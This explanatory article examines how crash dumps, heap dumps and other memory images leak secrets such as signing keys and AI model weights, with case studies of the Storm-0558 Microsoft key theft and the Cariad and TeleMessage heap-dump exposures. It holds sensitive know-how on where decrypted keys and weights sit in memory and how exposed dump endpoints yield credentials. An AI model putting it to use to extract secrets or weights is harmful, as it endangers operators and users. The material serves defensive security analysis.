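# Crash Dumps and Debugging Files as a Route for Secrets out of Production Memory

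## What a crash dump contains and where it goes

A crash dump is a file that holds some or all of the memory of a program or machine, saved when it fails so that engineers can work out what went wrong. The practice goes back to the first years of digital computing. *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, an account of Microsoft's error-reporting system by its builders, reports that when a program crashed on the Whirlwind I computer in 1951, the machine displayed its memory on a screen as octal digits. An automatic camera photographed the screen onto microfilm, and the programmers had the film the next morning. Modern systems write a file instead, and often send it over a network to whoever maintains the software.

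A crash dump is also a security problem, because the memory of a working program contains its passwords and keys. In 2023 Microsoft said that intruders had probably obtained one of its signing keys from a crash dump, but in March 2024 it corrected that report, *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), to say that it had found no dump containing the key. Companies that run AI models can also lose the models' weights this way. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the model's code they are enough to run it.

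### Why secrets lie readable in memory

Data at rest sits on a disk, data in transit crosses a network, and data in use is in memory while a processor works on it. Encryption on disks and networks is now routine, but *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) calls protection of data in use "the new frontier". The paper comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes such protection.

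When a user enters the right password, a login server issues a token, a short record of who the user is and when the login expires, and signs it with a secret number called the signing key. Other services check the signature and admit the user without asking for the password again, so anyone who has the key can forge a token for any user. The operator can encrypt the key on disk and on its way to the server, but the processor needs the unencrypted key to compute a signature. The unencrypted key therefore stays in the server's memory, often for as long as the server runs. A hardware security module (HSM) keeps the key out of the server's memory because it is a separate device that computes signatures internally and never releases the key.

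A model server, which answers requests to an AI model, has no equally simple solution. It turns each request into numbers and multiplies them by the model's weights. The largest models in mid-2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assumes that the weights must be fully decrypted for this computation. Homomorphic encryption, which would allow arithmetic on the encrypted numbers, does not yet perform well enough at that scale. Even in a design built for secrecy, such as the one in NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the weights arrive encrypted but become readable in the memory of the processor and the GPU once a key-release service has checked the state of the machine and handed over a decryption key. The design relies on confidential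 computing, processor features that keep that memory unreadable to the host machine and its operators.

The decryption key deserves as much attention as the weights. A typical key is 32 bytes long, while the weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept that the encrypted weight file may be kept in ordinary cloud storage, which is less protected than the model server, because nobody can use the file without the key. A thief who finds the key in a small dump and can also reach that storage doesn't need a dump that contains the weights.

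Programs could overwrite each secret as soon as they have used it, but even password managers often fail to do so. For *Keep your memory dump shut* (2024), researchers dumped the memory of password managers in a series of situations and searched the files for plain text. Four managers exposed the user's master password, the stored passwords or both in every situation but one.

### The kinds of memory image

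A memory image is any copy of memory contents, whether a crash, a debugger, a snapshot or an investigator produced it. Types of memory image differ in how much memory they copy and whose memory it is.

A small dump mostly records what the program was doing when it stopped. For programs on Microsoft's .NET platform, the "mini" type lists the loaded modules and threads and describes the error. According to Microsoft's documentation, it also includes every thread's stack, the memory where the thread keeps data for the functions it is running. If the login server failed while signing a token, part or all of the key could be on a stack. A model's weights are too large to fit on one. A "triage" type removes personal information such as file paths and passwords.

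A full process dump copies all the memory of one program. On Linux it is usually a core dump, which the Linux manual page *core(5)* defines as an image of the process's memory at the time it terminated, although administrators can exclude parts of that memory. The same page mentions a debugger command that makes a core dump of a running process, so a full dump doesn't require a crash. A full dump of a login server that signs tokens in its own memory contains the signing key. A full dump of a model server contains any weights that are in main memory at the time, such as those still being loaded, but may miss those already moved to the GPU.

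When the operating system itself fails, it produces a kernel dump, named after the kernel, which controls the rest of the system. Microsoft's *Varieties of Kernel-Mode Dump Files* lists five settings for Windows, from a small dump of 64 kilobytes to a complete one. The middle-sized kernel memory dump typically omits the memory of ordinary programs. A complete dump records all system memory, and Microsoft notes that it may contain data from whatever processes were running. A crash caused by a faulty network driver could therefore write the login server's key to a file even though the login server was working correctly. Larger files are more likely to reveal the cause of a crash, but the machine does not restart until it has finished writing them.

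A heap dump is a file, made on request or after a failure, that contains the objects a running Java program holds in memory. It labels the data with class and field names, which help programmers but also let a thief search for a field called "password".

GPUs have their own memory, and a GPU core dump records the state of the graphics processor when code running on it fails. According to *CUDA Core Dump*, Kaichao You's guide for developers of the open-source model server vLLM, an engineer has to switch the feature on, and it then saves the entire GPU context by default. For a large model, that is hundreds of gigabytes, including the weights. The guide calls a dump of that size impractical and recommends settings that leave the memory out.

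Finally, an operator can save a snapshot of a program's memory when nothing has failed, so that the program can restart quickly from that point. If the snapshot lets a model server restart without loading its weights, it must contain those weights.

### Why engineers want dumps

An operator could avoid most of the risk by turning dumps off. Google does this to protect what it calls powerful secrets, such as root access keys, even though it makes debugging harder. Few organisations do the same. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *Crash dumps and core dumps*, security advice for users of a programming language common in telephone and messaging systems, warns that an unexpected failure of the whole system is very difficult to understand without dumps.

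Many faults do not recur when an engineer tries to reproduce them. The standard example is a race condition, a fault whose result depends on which of two concurrent operations finishes first. Suppose one program checks whether a file may leave a machine while another copies out everything in the same folder. If the copy finishes first, a file that the check would have blocked has already left. A test may run thousands of times in the harmless order before this happens. Engineers also cannot always attach a debugger to a live service and wait for the fault, so the dump may be the only record of the one time it occurred.

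*Debugging in the (Very) Large* reports that, across seven sets of data from Windows, Office programs and other Microsoft products, programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to fix a bug reported automatically than one reported directly by a person. The automatic reports record the program's internal state, whereas people describe symptoms. Bugs in GPU code are harder to trace, since the code runs separately from the program that launched it and the error often surfaces somewhere else. Kaichao You describes a fault in vLLM where the error message pointed to code that combines results from several GPUs. The GPU core dump traced the fault to an unrelated routine, which had assumed a property that a new model, GLM-4.5V, lacked.

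None of this shows that engineers need the secrets. In another of You's examples, a dump without any GPU memory was enough to identify the faulty routine. But diagnosing harder faults can require data from memory as well as the fault's location, and nobody knows in advance which data. It is also hard to separate useful memory from sensitive memory. The people who built Microsoft's system concede that it cannot reliably find personal information in the memory it collects, so they try to collect less. Keys are also hard to find because a key looks like any other run of random bytes unless something marks it.

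### The life of a dump

The production environment is the set of restricted systems that run the live service and hold its secrets. According to Google's June 2026 description of its controls, an engineer who needs access to a production service must normally give a reason and get a second authorised person's approval. Temporary membership of a production role typically lasts less than a day, and when an engineer opens an emergency session on a machine, the system logs a full transcript. Microsoft requires background checks, dedicated accounts and hardware login tokens, and it blocks email and web browsing from its production environment because malware and phishing usually get in through them. A crash dump is created behind all of these controls but can lose them one by one.

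Suppose the login server tries to read an invalid address and the kernel stops the process. Until then, the kernel kept ordinary programs out of the server's memory, so only the server and someone with full administrative rights could read the key. The server also limited use of the key by signing tokens only for users who had logged in.

Next, a handler saves the memory. Linux either writes the dump file itself or passes the contents to a program that runs with administrative rights. On many Linux systems that program belongs to systemd, the software that starts and supervises services. By default it stores the dump in a fixed folder and writes an entry in the system log. The entry includes the command that started the crashed program and that program's environment variables, which are settings where operators often put passwords. The log entry and the dump expire separately, so a password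 can remain in the log after the dump is deleted.

Once the dump is in local storage, file permissions protect its contents instead of the kernel's safeguards for a running process. The machine's administrators can read it, as can any backup or monitoring software that runs with their rights. Anyone who reads the key from the dump can sign whatever they like on another machine without the login server logging it. Encrypting the original key file or weight file doesn't protect the dump, because the dump is a new file made from decrypted memory. Full-disk encryption protects the dump from someone who steals the disk, but not from someone who has logged in to the machine.

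Collection then moves the file off the machine. Sometimes this is necessary because the server runs in a container, an isolated package of software that the system destroys after a failure, so Kaichao You advises writing GPU core dumps to persistent storage. Anyone with access to that storage may then be able to read the dump. Microsoft's error-reporting system collects data in steps. Most reports contain only a label for the type of crash. If programmers need more, the system collects a small dump, and it collects a full memory dump only if the small one is not enough. Other tools collect whatever they find. GCVE's *CWE-528*, a public list of vulnerabilities of this type, includes one in Brocade's operating system for storage-network switches. A file server's password could end up in a core dump, which the switch's support tool then packed into a support file.

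The debugging environment, where engineers examine dumps and logs, is usually open to more people and software than production is. Microsoft's was on its internet-connected corporate network, which required secure logins and devices but allowed the email and web browsing that production forbade. An attacker who compromises an engineer's account in such an environment can sometimes read a file without a second person's approval. According to Microsoft's corrected account, a race condition affected whether a crash dump could leave the token-signing environment, and current policy prohibits moving such material out of production.

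The dump may go from the debugging environment to colleagues, attached to a bug report or saved on a laptop, or to the vendor of the failing software. Microsoft recommends small dumps as easy to send to technical support over the internet. Once the vendor has the file, its staff can read it, and so can anyone who breaks into the vendor's systems. The original operator does not run the security controls there. *Crashing Privacy* (Satvat, 2018) examined six years of leaked crash reports from a web browser and found 600 passwords and more than 20,000 session and token identifiers, some of which could let a stranger resume a user's login. Crash reports often contain much less than a full dump, so full dumps would probably have exposed more.

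Deletion is the last and least certain step. systemd removes core dumps after a few days by default, and BugSplat, a commercial crash-reporting service, removes full memory dumps after seven. Neither removes copies that someone has already downloaded. If an outsider may have read a key in the dump, the operator has to replace the key even after deleting the file. Stolen model weights are harder to deal with, because an operator can issue a new signing key in minutes but cannot make a stolen model stop working.

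### Three conditions for a leak

MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, has an entry for this one. MITRE's *CWE-528* covers any product that generates a core dump and stores it, transfers it or otherwise makes it accessible to unauthorised people. The entry concerns exposure, whatever the file contains and whether or not anyone takes it. For a secret to leak by this route, three things have to be true:

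1. The secret is in the file.
2. The file moves somewhere with weaker protection than the memory it came from.
3. Someone takes it.

The move can be short, from a process's memory to a folder on the same machine that too many accounts can read. Each condition also needs its own evidence. To prove that the secret was in the file, an investigator needs the dump or a reliable way to recreate it, but dumps expire within days. Transfer records show where the file went, and access logs show a theft, if anyone kept them. A stolen secret that turns up in use proves that someone took it, but not that it came from a dump. Microsoft's investigators, for example, knew that the intruders had the key but had no file that contained it.

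## Storm-0558: the stolen Microsoft signing key and the missing crash dump

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail and Outlook.com. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft called Storm-0558 used it to forge tokens and read other people's email. Microsoft has tracked the group as Antique Typhoon since August 2024. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board brought together US officials and private-sector security specialists to investigate major cyber incidents. For this review, it questioned 20 organisations, including Microsoft.

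### The intrusion

Storm-0558 got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Several sources told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the group has ties to the Chinese government and conducts espionage. Its victims included the US Commerce Secretary, the US ambassador to China and a member of Congress. It could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It could have taken far more, because the key gave access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Microsoft believes the group chose few targets to avoid detection.

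The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion. It paid for a premium licence that included a log of every access to a mailbox. Its security team had used the log to work out which applications normally opened mailboxes and had written a rule that raised an alert when something else did. The team noticed anomalies on 15 June 2023 and saw several of these alerts on 16 June. Although the rule had produced false alarms before, the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Few of the other victims, if any, had paid for the same log.

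Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or broken into devices. Its early advice led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to spend two days collecting victims' devices, on the theory that the intruders were stealing tokens from them. On 26 June Microsoft realised that its identity system had never issued the tokens, although they carried valid signatures from the 2016 key. By 3 July it had revoked the key and replaced other signing keys. Microsoft's systems no longer signed anything with the revoked key, so investigators could attribute any new signature from it to the intruders.

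The stolen key was for consumer accounts and should not have given access to government mailboxes. Microsoft signs consumer and work logins with separate keys, and a service that receives a token checks its signature against a public list of valid keys. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing both sets of keys at one address for applications that serve both kinds of user. Services using that address then had to check both that the signature was valid and that the key was meant for that type of account. Microsoft's code libraries checked the signature but left the account check to each service's developers. When the mail system's developers switched to the shared address in 2022, they assumed the libraries did both checks. The mail system therefore accepted requests for work email signed with a consumer key. These dates imply that a key stolen in 2021 could not have been used on work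 mailboxes until 2022. Microsoft does not know when Storm-0558 discovered that the key worked on them, but suspects the group did so by trial and error.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but delayed because it had difficulty strengthening the consumer key system. Staff replaced the keys in that system by hand until 2021, when, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. The system for work accounts already replaced its keys automatically, but the consumer system had no alert for keys that had grown too old. Microsoft's later explanation centred on a crash in April 2021, a month after the planned retirement date. If Microsoft had retired the key on time, a thief who found it in a dump could not have used it in 2023, and it might not have been in the signing system's memory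 at all.

### Microsoft's account of September 2023

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft announced that it had finished its technical investigation and explained how the key had probably escaped. In its account, events ran as follows:

1. In April 2021 the system that signed consumer logins crashed and saved a crash dump of the failed process.
2. Such dumps leave out sensitive data and should not contain the signing key, but a race condition let the key into this one.
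3. Microsoft's systems did not detect the key in the dump.
4. Someone moved the dump, which Microsoft then believed to contain no key, from the isolated production network to the debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network. Credential scanning, an automatic search of files for passwords and keys, did not find the key there either.
5. At some point after April 2021, Storm-0558 took over the corporate account of a Microsoft engineer who had access to the debugging environment.
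6. The group used that account to take the dump. Microsoft had no logs of the theft, because its retention policies had not preserved them, but called it "the most probable mechanism by which the actor acquired the key".

Microsoft qualified only the last of these steps. It wrote that its investigation had "found" the crash and the move, and it stated as fact that the key had been in the file. It described the race condition, the failed detection and the failed scan as faults it had already corrected. *Microsoft’s “top notch” China hack post-mortem was "troubling" speculation*, from the technology news site The Stack, quotes a commentator who had welcomed the post as a new standard of openness. The article points out that the one caveat misled readers into thinking Microsoft lacked only a record of the theft, when it also had no evidence that the key had been in a dump.

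Microsoft's explanation was easy to believe because no step in it required unusual skill or an unusual mistake. Programs crash, engineers move dumps to where they can study them, and intruders take over engineers' accounts. The explanation also included a month and a named type of software fault, and readers could reasonably assume that Microsoft had got such details from the dump file itself.

### The correction of March 2024

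On 12 March 2024 Microsoft added a correction above the original text, which it left in place. The main point was that "we have not found a crash dump containing the impacted key material". Microsoft first summarized the original September post as saying that the intruders' access "may have resulted" from a crash dump in 2021, which is milder than the post's actual wording.

Microsoft did not explain what happened to the April 2021 crash dump. Its staff may have examined the file and found no key in it, which would be strong evidence against the September account. Or the file may no longer have existed, which would leave that account possible but unproven.

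Microsoft also changed its explanation of the race condition. In September, it said the race condition had let the key into a crash dump that should not have contained it. In March, it wrote that the race condition affected whether the dump could leave the signing environment, not whether the key could be in the dump. Microsoft has not described the two operations involved, but they may have been a check on the file and the transfer that copied it out.

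If the software left sensitive data out of dumps and the race condition did not interfere with that, something else must have let the key through, and Microsoft has not named it. Microsoft told the Board only that a dump could have included key material. The September post still ends with a list of repairs that includes the race condition "that allowed the signing key to be present in crash dumps". By Microsoft's later description, fixing it would not have kept keys out of dumps, though it may have stopped dumps from getting out.

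In September Microsoft reported that the dump had been moved to the corporate network and called this consistent with its standard debugging process. In March it explained that it had meant that moving such material "was not prohibited in the past, and thus could have happened".

In September, Microsoft claimed that its credential scanners had missed the key and that it had corrected the problem. In March, it wrote that it had found limitations in the scanning technology and would address them as it discovered them. Scanners do miss keys, but without a dump that contained this one, there is no evidence that they missed it, and the key may not have been in the files they scanned.

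The September explanation was still correct that Storm-0558 had taken over an engineer's account in 2021 and that Microsoft had no logs that could show whether the group used that account to steal the key.

### The Review Board's investigation

The Cyber Safety Review Board learned that the crash dump was one of 46 hypotheses about the theft that Microsoft drew up after identifying the key in June 2023. They ranged from an insider stealing the key when Microsoft created it to an adversary breaking the cryptography with a quantum computer. Microsoft assigned each hypothesis to a team, which had to try to prove how the theft had happened, that the same method would no longer work, and that Microsoft would detect another attempt. Nine months later, the teams were still working, and Microsoft was also searching its whole network for copies of the key.

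The Board also gave details about the engineer's account that Microsoft had left out of its post. In April 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, which made 5G and other networking technology. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already broken into an Affirmed engineer's device because of the engineer's expertise in that field. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials that worked from the compromised device. The intruders captured a login token and reused it to pose as the engineer. With this access, they opened documents on Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. Microsoft concluded that they were looking for information about identity systems and how it managed Azure, its cloud platform.

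Microsoft thinks the 2021 intrusion probably led to the theft of the key, mainly because it knows of no other time Storm-0558 entered its network. It has no direct evidence connecting the two, but the group's history makes the connection plausible. Google told the Board that it had linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. In that campaign, the intruders tried to learn which engineers worked on login software and how companies managed the keys for their login cookies. A group with those interests would have wanted a signing key if it found one in a debugging environment, but it would also have had reason to look for one elsewhere.

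The Board criticised Microsoft's delay in correcting the September post almost as strongly as the security failures. In a November 2023 interview, Microsoft told the Board it had realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate. When the Board asked in writing about an update, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose privileged legal advice. It had also told the Board early in the review that the errors were "not material". On 5 March 2024 it wrote that an update would appear soon, and it published the correction a week later, six months after the original post.

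The Board disagreed that the errors were immaterial. Unless a company knows how a thief took a key, it can't be sure it has closed the route, and neither can its customers. The September post had given customers the impression that Microsoft had found and closed the route. The Board also noted that nobody had established whether Storm-0558 had taken other keys or sensitive data too.

Members of Congress pursued the question when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified before the House Committee on Homeland Security on 13 June 2024. Smith accepted responsibility for every finding in the Board's report. Committee members stressed many times that neither the public nor the government knew how the intruders had obtained the key (Miller, 2024, *TRANSCRIPT*). Smith's explanation for the delay did not satisfy Representative Clay Higgins, who pointed out that customers had gone six months without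 an update. "I don't really accept that answer," Higgins told Smith, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk.

### How likely is the crash-dump explanation?

Two published statements about this seem to conflict. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that Microsoft came to consider the crash-dump theory no more probable than the others after determining that it had no evidence of the key in a dump. But Microsoft wrote in its published correction that its "leading hypothesis remains that operational errors resulted in key material leaving" the signing environment, and that the intruders then reached the material in a debugging environment through the engineer's account.

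The Board based its statement on its interviews with Microsoft and the company's written answers. The statement also fits the evidence the Board reviewed, which included no dump containing the key, no log of a theft and no other sign that anyone had moved the key improperly. Microsoft based its hypothesis on the intruder's access and the lack of evidence for other explanations. In 2021, an intruder interested in identity systems was inside the corporate network, using an account that could reach the debugging environment, and no rule at the time stopped engineers from moving dumps there. Microsoft found no sign of a break-in to the signing system and no evidence of a malicious insider.

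The two statements can be partly reconciled, because Microsoft does not mention a crash dump in its hypothesis. Key material could also have reached the debugging environment in a log or in a settings file that someone copied by hand. An explanation that covers all these routes is at least as probable as any one of them, so "operational errors" could remain the leading hypothesis even if a crash dump was no longer the most likely route. But Microsoft did not draw this distinction in its correction, and the Board took the correction to mean that Microsoft had not withdrawn the dump as a likely cause. The security writer Uren (2024) argues in *CSRB Lashes Microsoft’s ‘Cascade of Security Failures’ + Supply Chain Compromises* that the failure to find a dump with the key moved the theory from "most probable" to "theoretically possible", and that Microsoft stayed attached to it even as it became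 less likely.

Microsoft found no break-in to the signing system, but this is strong evidence only if its records would have revealed one. The Board found that Microsoft lacked the logs to determine how or when the theft happened, which weakens the argument from elimination. The 2021 intrusion stands out partly because Microsoft detected it. The key had existed since 2016, and an intruder could have taken it at any time in the seven years before the theft was discovered, including years for which Microsoft may have kept no useful records.

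### The evidence for each condition

A secret leaks through a crash dump only if the dump contains it, the dump is moved somewhere with weaker protection, and someone takes it. Microsoft's September 2023 account appeared to provide evidence for the first two conditions and reason to strongly suspect the third. The corrected account does not prove any of the three.

Nobody has shown that the stolen key was in a crash dump, though Microsoft accepts that it could have been. Dumps from the signing system were supposed to omit keys, and Microsoft has withdrawn its only explanation of how this one could have been included.

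The evidence that the file moved is somewhat better. Microsoft has acknowledged that its rules allowed dumps to leave the signing environment and that a race condition affected whether they could. This shows that dumps could leave, but not that one containing the key did. The Cyber Safety Review Board saw no evidence that the key had been moved improperly in any form.

Storm-0558 could use the engineer's account to reach the place where a dump would have been. The forged tokens show that the group had the key, but they are equally consistent with the rival hypotheses about how it got the key.

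Storm-0558 stole the signing key by an unknown route. A crash dump is one possible route and has not been disproved, but the case cannot serve as a confirmed example of a key leaking through one. Microsoft prohibited the removal of such dumps after the incident, which was sensible whether or not a dump had caused it.

### What the logs could have settled

Logs of who opened or copied files in the debugging environment might have settled the matter. A record of the engineer's account downloading a dump from the signing system would have made Microsoft's September explanation very strong, even without the dump itself. If the logs were complete and contained no such download, Microsoft could have ruled out the engineer's account as the means of theft and turned to other hypotheses.

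The difficulty was the gap of about 26 months between the crash in April 2021 and the State Department's warning on 16 June 2023. Microsoft has not disclosed how long it kept the relevant logs, but we can work out which logs would have remained on the day of the warning under various retention periods.

| Logs kept for | Oldest surviving entry on 16 June 2023 | What survives from April–August 2021 |
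|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Mid-May 2023 | Nothing |
| 6 months | Mid-December 2022 | Nothing |
| 1 year | Mid-June 2022 | Nothing |
| 2 years | Mid-June 2021 | The last 11 weeks or so of the intrusion, but not the crash |
| 27 months | Mid-March 2021 | The crash and the whole intrusion |

Logs kept for less than about 22 months would have covered none of the period when Storm-0558 was using the engineer's account, and logs kept for 22 to 26 months would have covered only the later part. Those logs might have recorded the theft if it happened late in the summer, but Microsoft could not have used them to rule out an earlier theft, and any record of the dump's move in April would have been lost. These figures assume that Microsoft stopped deleting old logs on the day of the warning, but it did not identify the stolen key until ten days later, and before then it had no reason to preserve records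 of a debugging environment.

Short log retention also left the start of the 2023 break-ins uncertain. Microsoft dated the first ones to 15 May, but that date depended on logs it typically kept for 30 days, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the break-ins might have begun earlier. Microsoft turned on the detailed mailbox log for victims without the premium licence only after the discovery, so it had no earlier data from that log to give them.

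The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to their identity systems and the private keys in them. They should keep those logs while a key is in active use and for at least two years after it expires, and perhaps keep some of the most valuable logs for ten years. For the 2016 key, which still worked in June 2023, this rule would have preserved records from its whole life until at least the middle of 2025. Microsoft's new logging standard instead sets a minimum of two years, and its engineering teams were still adopting it when the company published *Securing our future* (2025). If logs had been kept for only two years, the records from the month of the 2021 crash would have been gone before anyone raised the alarm in 2023.

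Even perfect file-access logs would not show what a file contained, so Microsoft would still have needed the dump itself. But keeping every dump from a signing system for years is risky, because each one might hold a key that somebody could steal. A company can preserve some of the evidence at less risk by deleting each dump quickly and keeping a record of its origin, movements and deletion for years. With such a record, Microsoft could have determined whether the April 2021 dump had ever left production.

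The Board also recommended measures that limit the harm from a stolen key. Google records many of the credentials it issues in a database and checks incoming credentials against it, so a forged token fails even if its signature is valid. Amazon gives each customer's users their own keys and uses them to derive signatures that each authorise only one specific action, so no single customer's key could open everyone's mail. Replacing keys automatically every month or so would leave a thief little time to use one. Each of these measures would have helped in 2023 whether the key came from a crash dump, an insider or a source Microsoft had not thought of.

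### The search for the route since 2024

Microsoft has continued to strengthen the system but has not announced how the key was stolen. By April 2025 it had moved its token-signing keys into protected hardware and was moving the signing services to machines with encrypted memory. Microsoft wrote that these changes helped to block "the attack vectors that we suspect the actor used". The word "suspect" and the plural "vectors" indicate that, more than a year after the correction, Microsoft was still not claiming to know the route.

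*Securing our future* (2026), Microsoft's July 2026 summary of the same security programme, reported progress on login security, network isolation and the separation of credentials between environments, but did not mention Storm-0558. Neither summary indicates how many of the 46 hypotheses Microsoft has ruled out, and no public account since then appears to have identified how the key was stolen.

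## Cariad and TeleMessage: memory files left open on the web

Microsoft never found a dump containing its stolen key, but outsiders did download memory files from two other companies, Cariad and TeleMessage. They read the secrets in the files and used some of them to get further into the companies' systems. Cariad writes software for the car maker Volkswagen, and TeleMessage archives chat messages for banks and government agencies. Each company was running a Java program that would send a heap dump of its memory to anyone who requested one over the web, and neither leak began with a crash.

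### A heap dump on request

Both programs used Spring Boot, a framework of ready-made code for building web services in Java. Its diagnostic component, Actuator, gives operators a set of web addresses for checking on a running service. One address reports whether the service is healthy, and another returns a heap dump. According to Spring's documentation page *Heap Dump (heapdump)*, anyone who can reach that address can get the file with one ordinary web request. If a program is slowly running out of memory, an engineer can use the file to see what is filling it without logging in to the machine.

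The file contains the data the program is handling at that moment, and is likely to contain its passwords for databases and cloud storage too. A Java program commonly loads these passwords when it starts and keeps them in memory for as long as it needs to connect.

An operator can restrict, scan or delete a crash dump before it leaves the machine, but Actuator creates a heap dump and returns it in response to a single request. Nobody at the company has to decide to send the file, whereas a customer must choose to upload one to a vendor's support staff. If the endpoint is enabled, reachable from the internet and requires no login, nothing else protects the contents.

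### Cariad

Cariad collects data from Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Škoda cars whose owners have registered for online services. On 26 November 2024 the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), Europe's largest hacker association, warned the company that outsiders could access this data. The club and the news magazine *Der Spiegel* made the leak public on 27 December.

Accounts differ on who found the Cariad leak. heise online's *Stored in the cloud* credits an anonymous whistleblower, while Schuman (2025), in *Volkswagen massive data leak caused by a failure to secure AWS credentials*, describes a search by a security analyst known as Flüpke. Flüpke and the data journalist Michael Kreil presented the case at the Chaos Computer Club's annual congress, and state in their slides, *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* ("We know where your car is parked"), that someone had passed them the data.

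The accounts agree on how the access worked. An internal Cariad application returned its heap dump without requiring a password. The dump contained working credentials, in plain text, for the Amazon cloud storage where Cariad kept the data from the cars. A standard tool that prints the readable parts of a binary file was enough to find them.

The same dump contained a client ID and client secret, which one program uses like a username and password to identify itself to another. These worked on the Volkswagen Group's identity service. Schuman reports that anyone who had them could submit a customer's user ID and receive a token that let them act as that customer, without the customer's password. The tokens gave access to personal data but not to a car's controls. Volkswagen's own service would have issued these tokens, whereas Storm-0558 had to forge its tokens with a stolen signing key.

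Flüpke and Kreil list what the credentials made available:

| Data | Amount | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment records | More than 15 million | Vehicle identification number, model, year, country, user ID |
| Customer records | More than 600,000 | User ID, name, email address; for some, date of birth, mobile number and postal address |
| Event data | 9.5 terabytes | Status messages from the cars, including locations |

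The widely reported figure of 800,000 cars refers to the 807,357 with location data. For 468,721 of them, the coordinates had six decimal places, which fixes a position to about 10 centimetres. The coordinates for the other 338,636 had one decimal place, which fixes a position to about 10 kilometres. The store contained 893 million coordinates, or roughly 1,100 per car. Kreil showed that the more precise coordinates revealed where a driver lived, worked and shopped, and which cars regularly parked at an intelligence agency or a brothel. *Der Spiegel* checked the data against the movements of two German politicians.

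According to the electronics news site Evertiq, Volkswagen replied that the CCC had extracted individual customers' data "only by bypassing several security mechanisms". It added that this had taken a high level of expertise and considerable time. The extraction did take several steps, but the first file had no password, and the later mechanisms accepted the credentials because they were genuine. The CCC's spokesman, Linus Neumann, compared the dump to a "huge bunch of keys" under a doormat that was much too small.

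Cariad also pointed out that it stored the car data under pseudonyms, so the club had to combine several data sets to identify anyone. The dump gave access to more than one of those sets, which weakens that defence. The enrolment records matched vehicles to user IDs, and the customer records matched those IDs to names.

Volkswagen told customers that the leak had not affected sensitive information such as passwords or payment data. In *Comment on the VW data breach*, an editorial for the computer magazine *iX*, Steevens objects that a record of someone's movements is far more sensitive than a login or a card number.

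The club praised Cariad's technical staff, who closed the access on the day they received its report. But Flüpke and Kreil note that the company forgot to disable one of the compromised passwords. According to Schuman, Volkswagen did invalidate the Amazon credentials after the warning.

Nobody has shown that a criminal or a foreign intelligence service took the data. Digitpatrox's *Customer data from 800,000 electric cars and owners exposed online* reports that Cariad found no evidence of access by anyone except the Chaos Computer Club. The same article says a team working for *Der Spiegel* reached the data with freely available software, so either Cariad counted that team as part of the club or its records missed them. The error dated from the summer, so the data had been exposed for months. As with Microsoft's search for a break-in, the finding is only as reliable as the logs. Cariad would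 have needed logs that let it distinguish a thief's use of valid credentials from the application's own.

### TeleMessage

TeleMessage, an Israeli company owned by the archiving firm Smarsh, sells modified versions of Signal, WhatsApp, Telegram and WeChat to organisations that have to keep records of their staff's messages. On 1 May 2025 a news photograph showed Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, using TeleMessage's version of Signal. Two days later an anonymous hacker told the journalist Micah Lee about breaking into the company. Lee and Cox (2025) reported in *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked* that the hacker had been curious about TeleMessage's security and got past it in 15 to 20 minutes.

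Signal encrypts each message so that only the phones at either end can read it. TeleMessage's version did the same between phones, but it then sent a decrypted copy to the company's archive server, which forwarded it to an email or file server of the customer's choice. Lee (2025), in *Despite misleading marketing, Israeli company TeleMessage, used by Trump officials*, worked this out from the app's source code and checked it against the hacked data. TeleMessage had advertised end-to-end encryption from the phone to the customer's archive. If the app had provided it, TeleMessage's server would have handled only ciphertext, and a dump of its memory would have contained no readable messages.

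The archive server's heap-dump address required no login. Each request returned a file of roughly 150 megabytes containing a snapshot of the server's memory at that moment, according to Lee (2025) in *How the knock-off Signal app used by Trump officials got hacked*. On 4 May the hacker loaded the address repeatedly and collected 2,729 files.

Lee wrote software to extract every complete data record from the files and discard exact duplicates. *TeleMessage customers include DC Police, Andreessen Horowitz, JP Morgan, and hundreds more* (Lee, 2025) reports that the results included 60,012 messages, of which 36,388 were in plain text. Nearly 38,000 came from WhatsApp and 141 from Signal. About 80 per cent dated from May 2025, and the oldest was from November 2022. Lee warns that some messages still appear more than once and that the sample isn't representative, because it contains only what happened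 to be in memory on one Sunday. It might include just one message from a group chat.

Login records in the dumps also contained email addresses from probable TeleMessage customers, including JP Morgan, Scotiabank, US Customs and Border Protection, the Secret Service and the White House. Lee found no messages from cabinet members and, at first, nothing obviously sensitive. By August, Lee had identified WhatsApp messages from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and from Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI (Lee, 2025, *We are currently clean on OPSEC*).

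Lee and Cox report that the hacker also found usernames and passwords for TeleMessage's administration panel in the dumps and used them to log in. A screenshot of the panel listed the names and contact details of what may have been 747 customs officials. Lee found private keys in the dumps as well.

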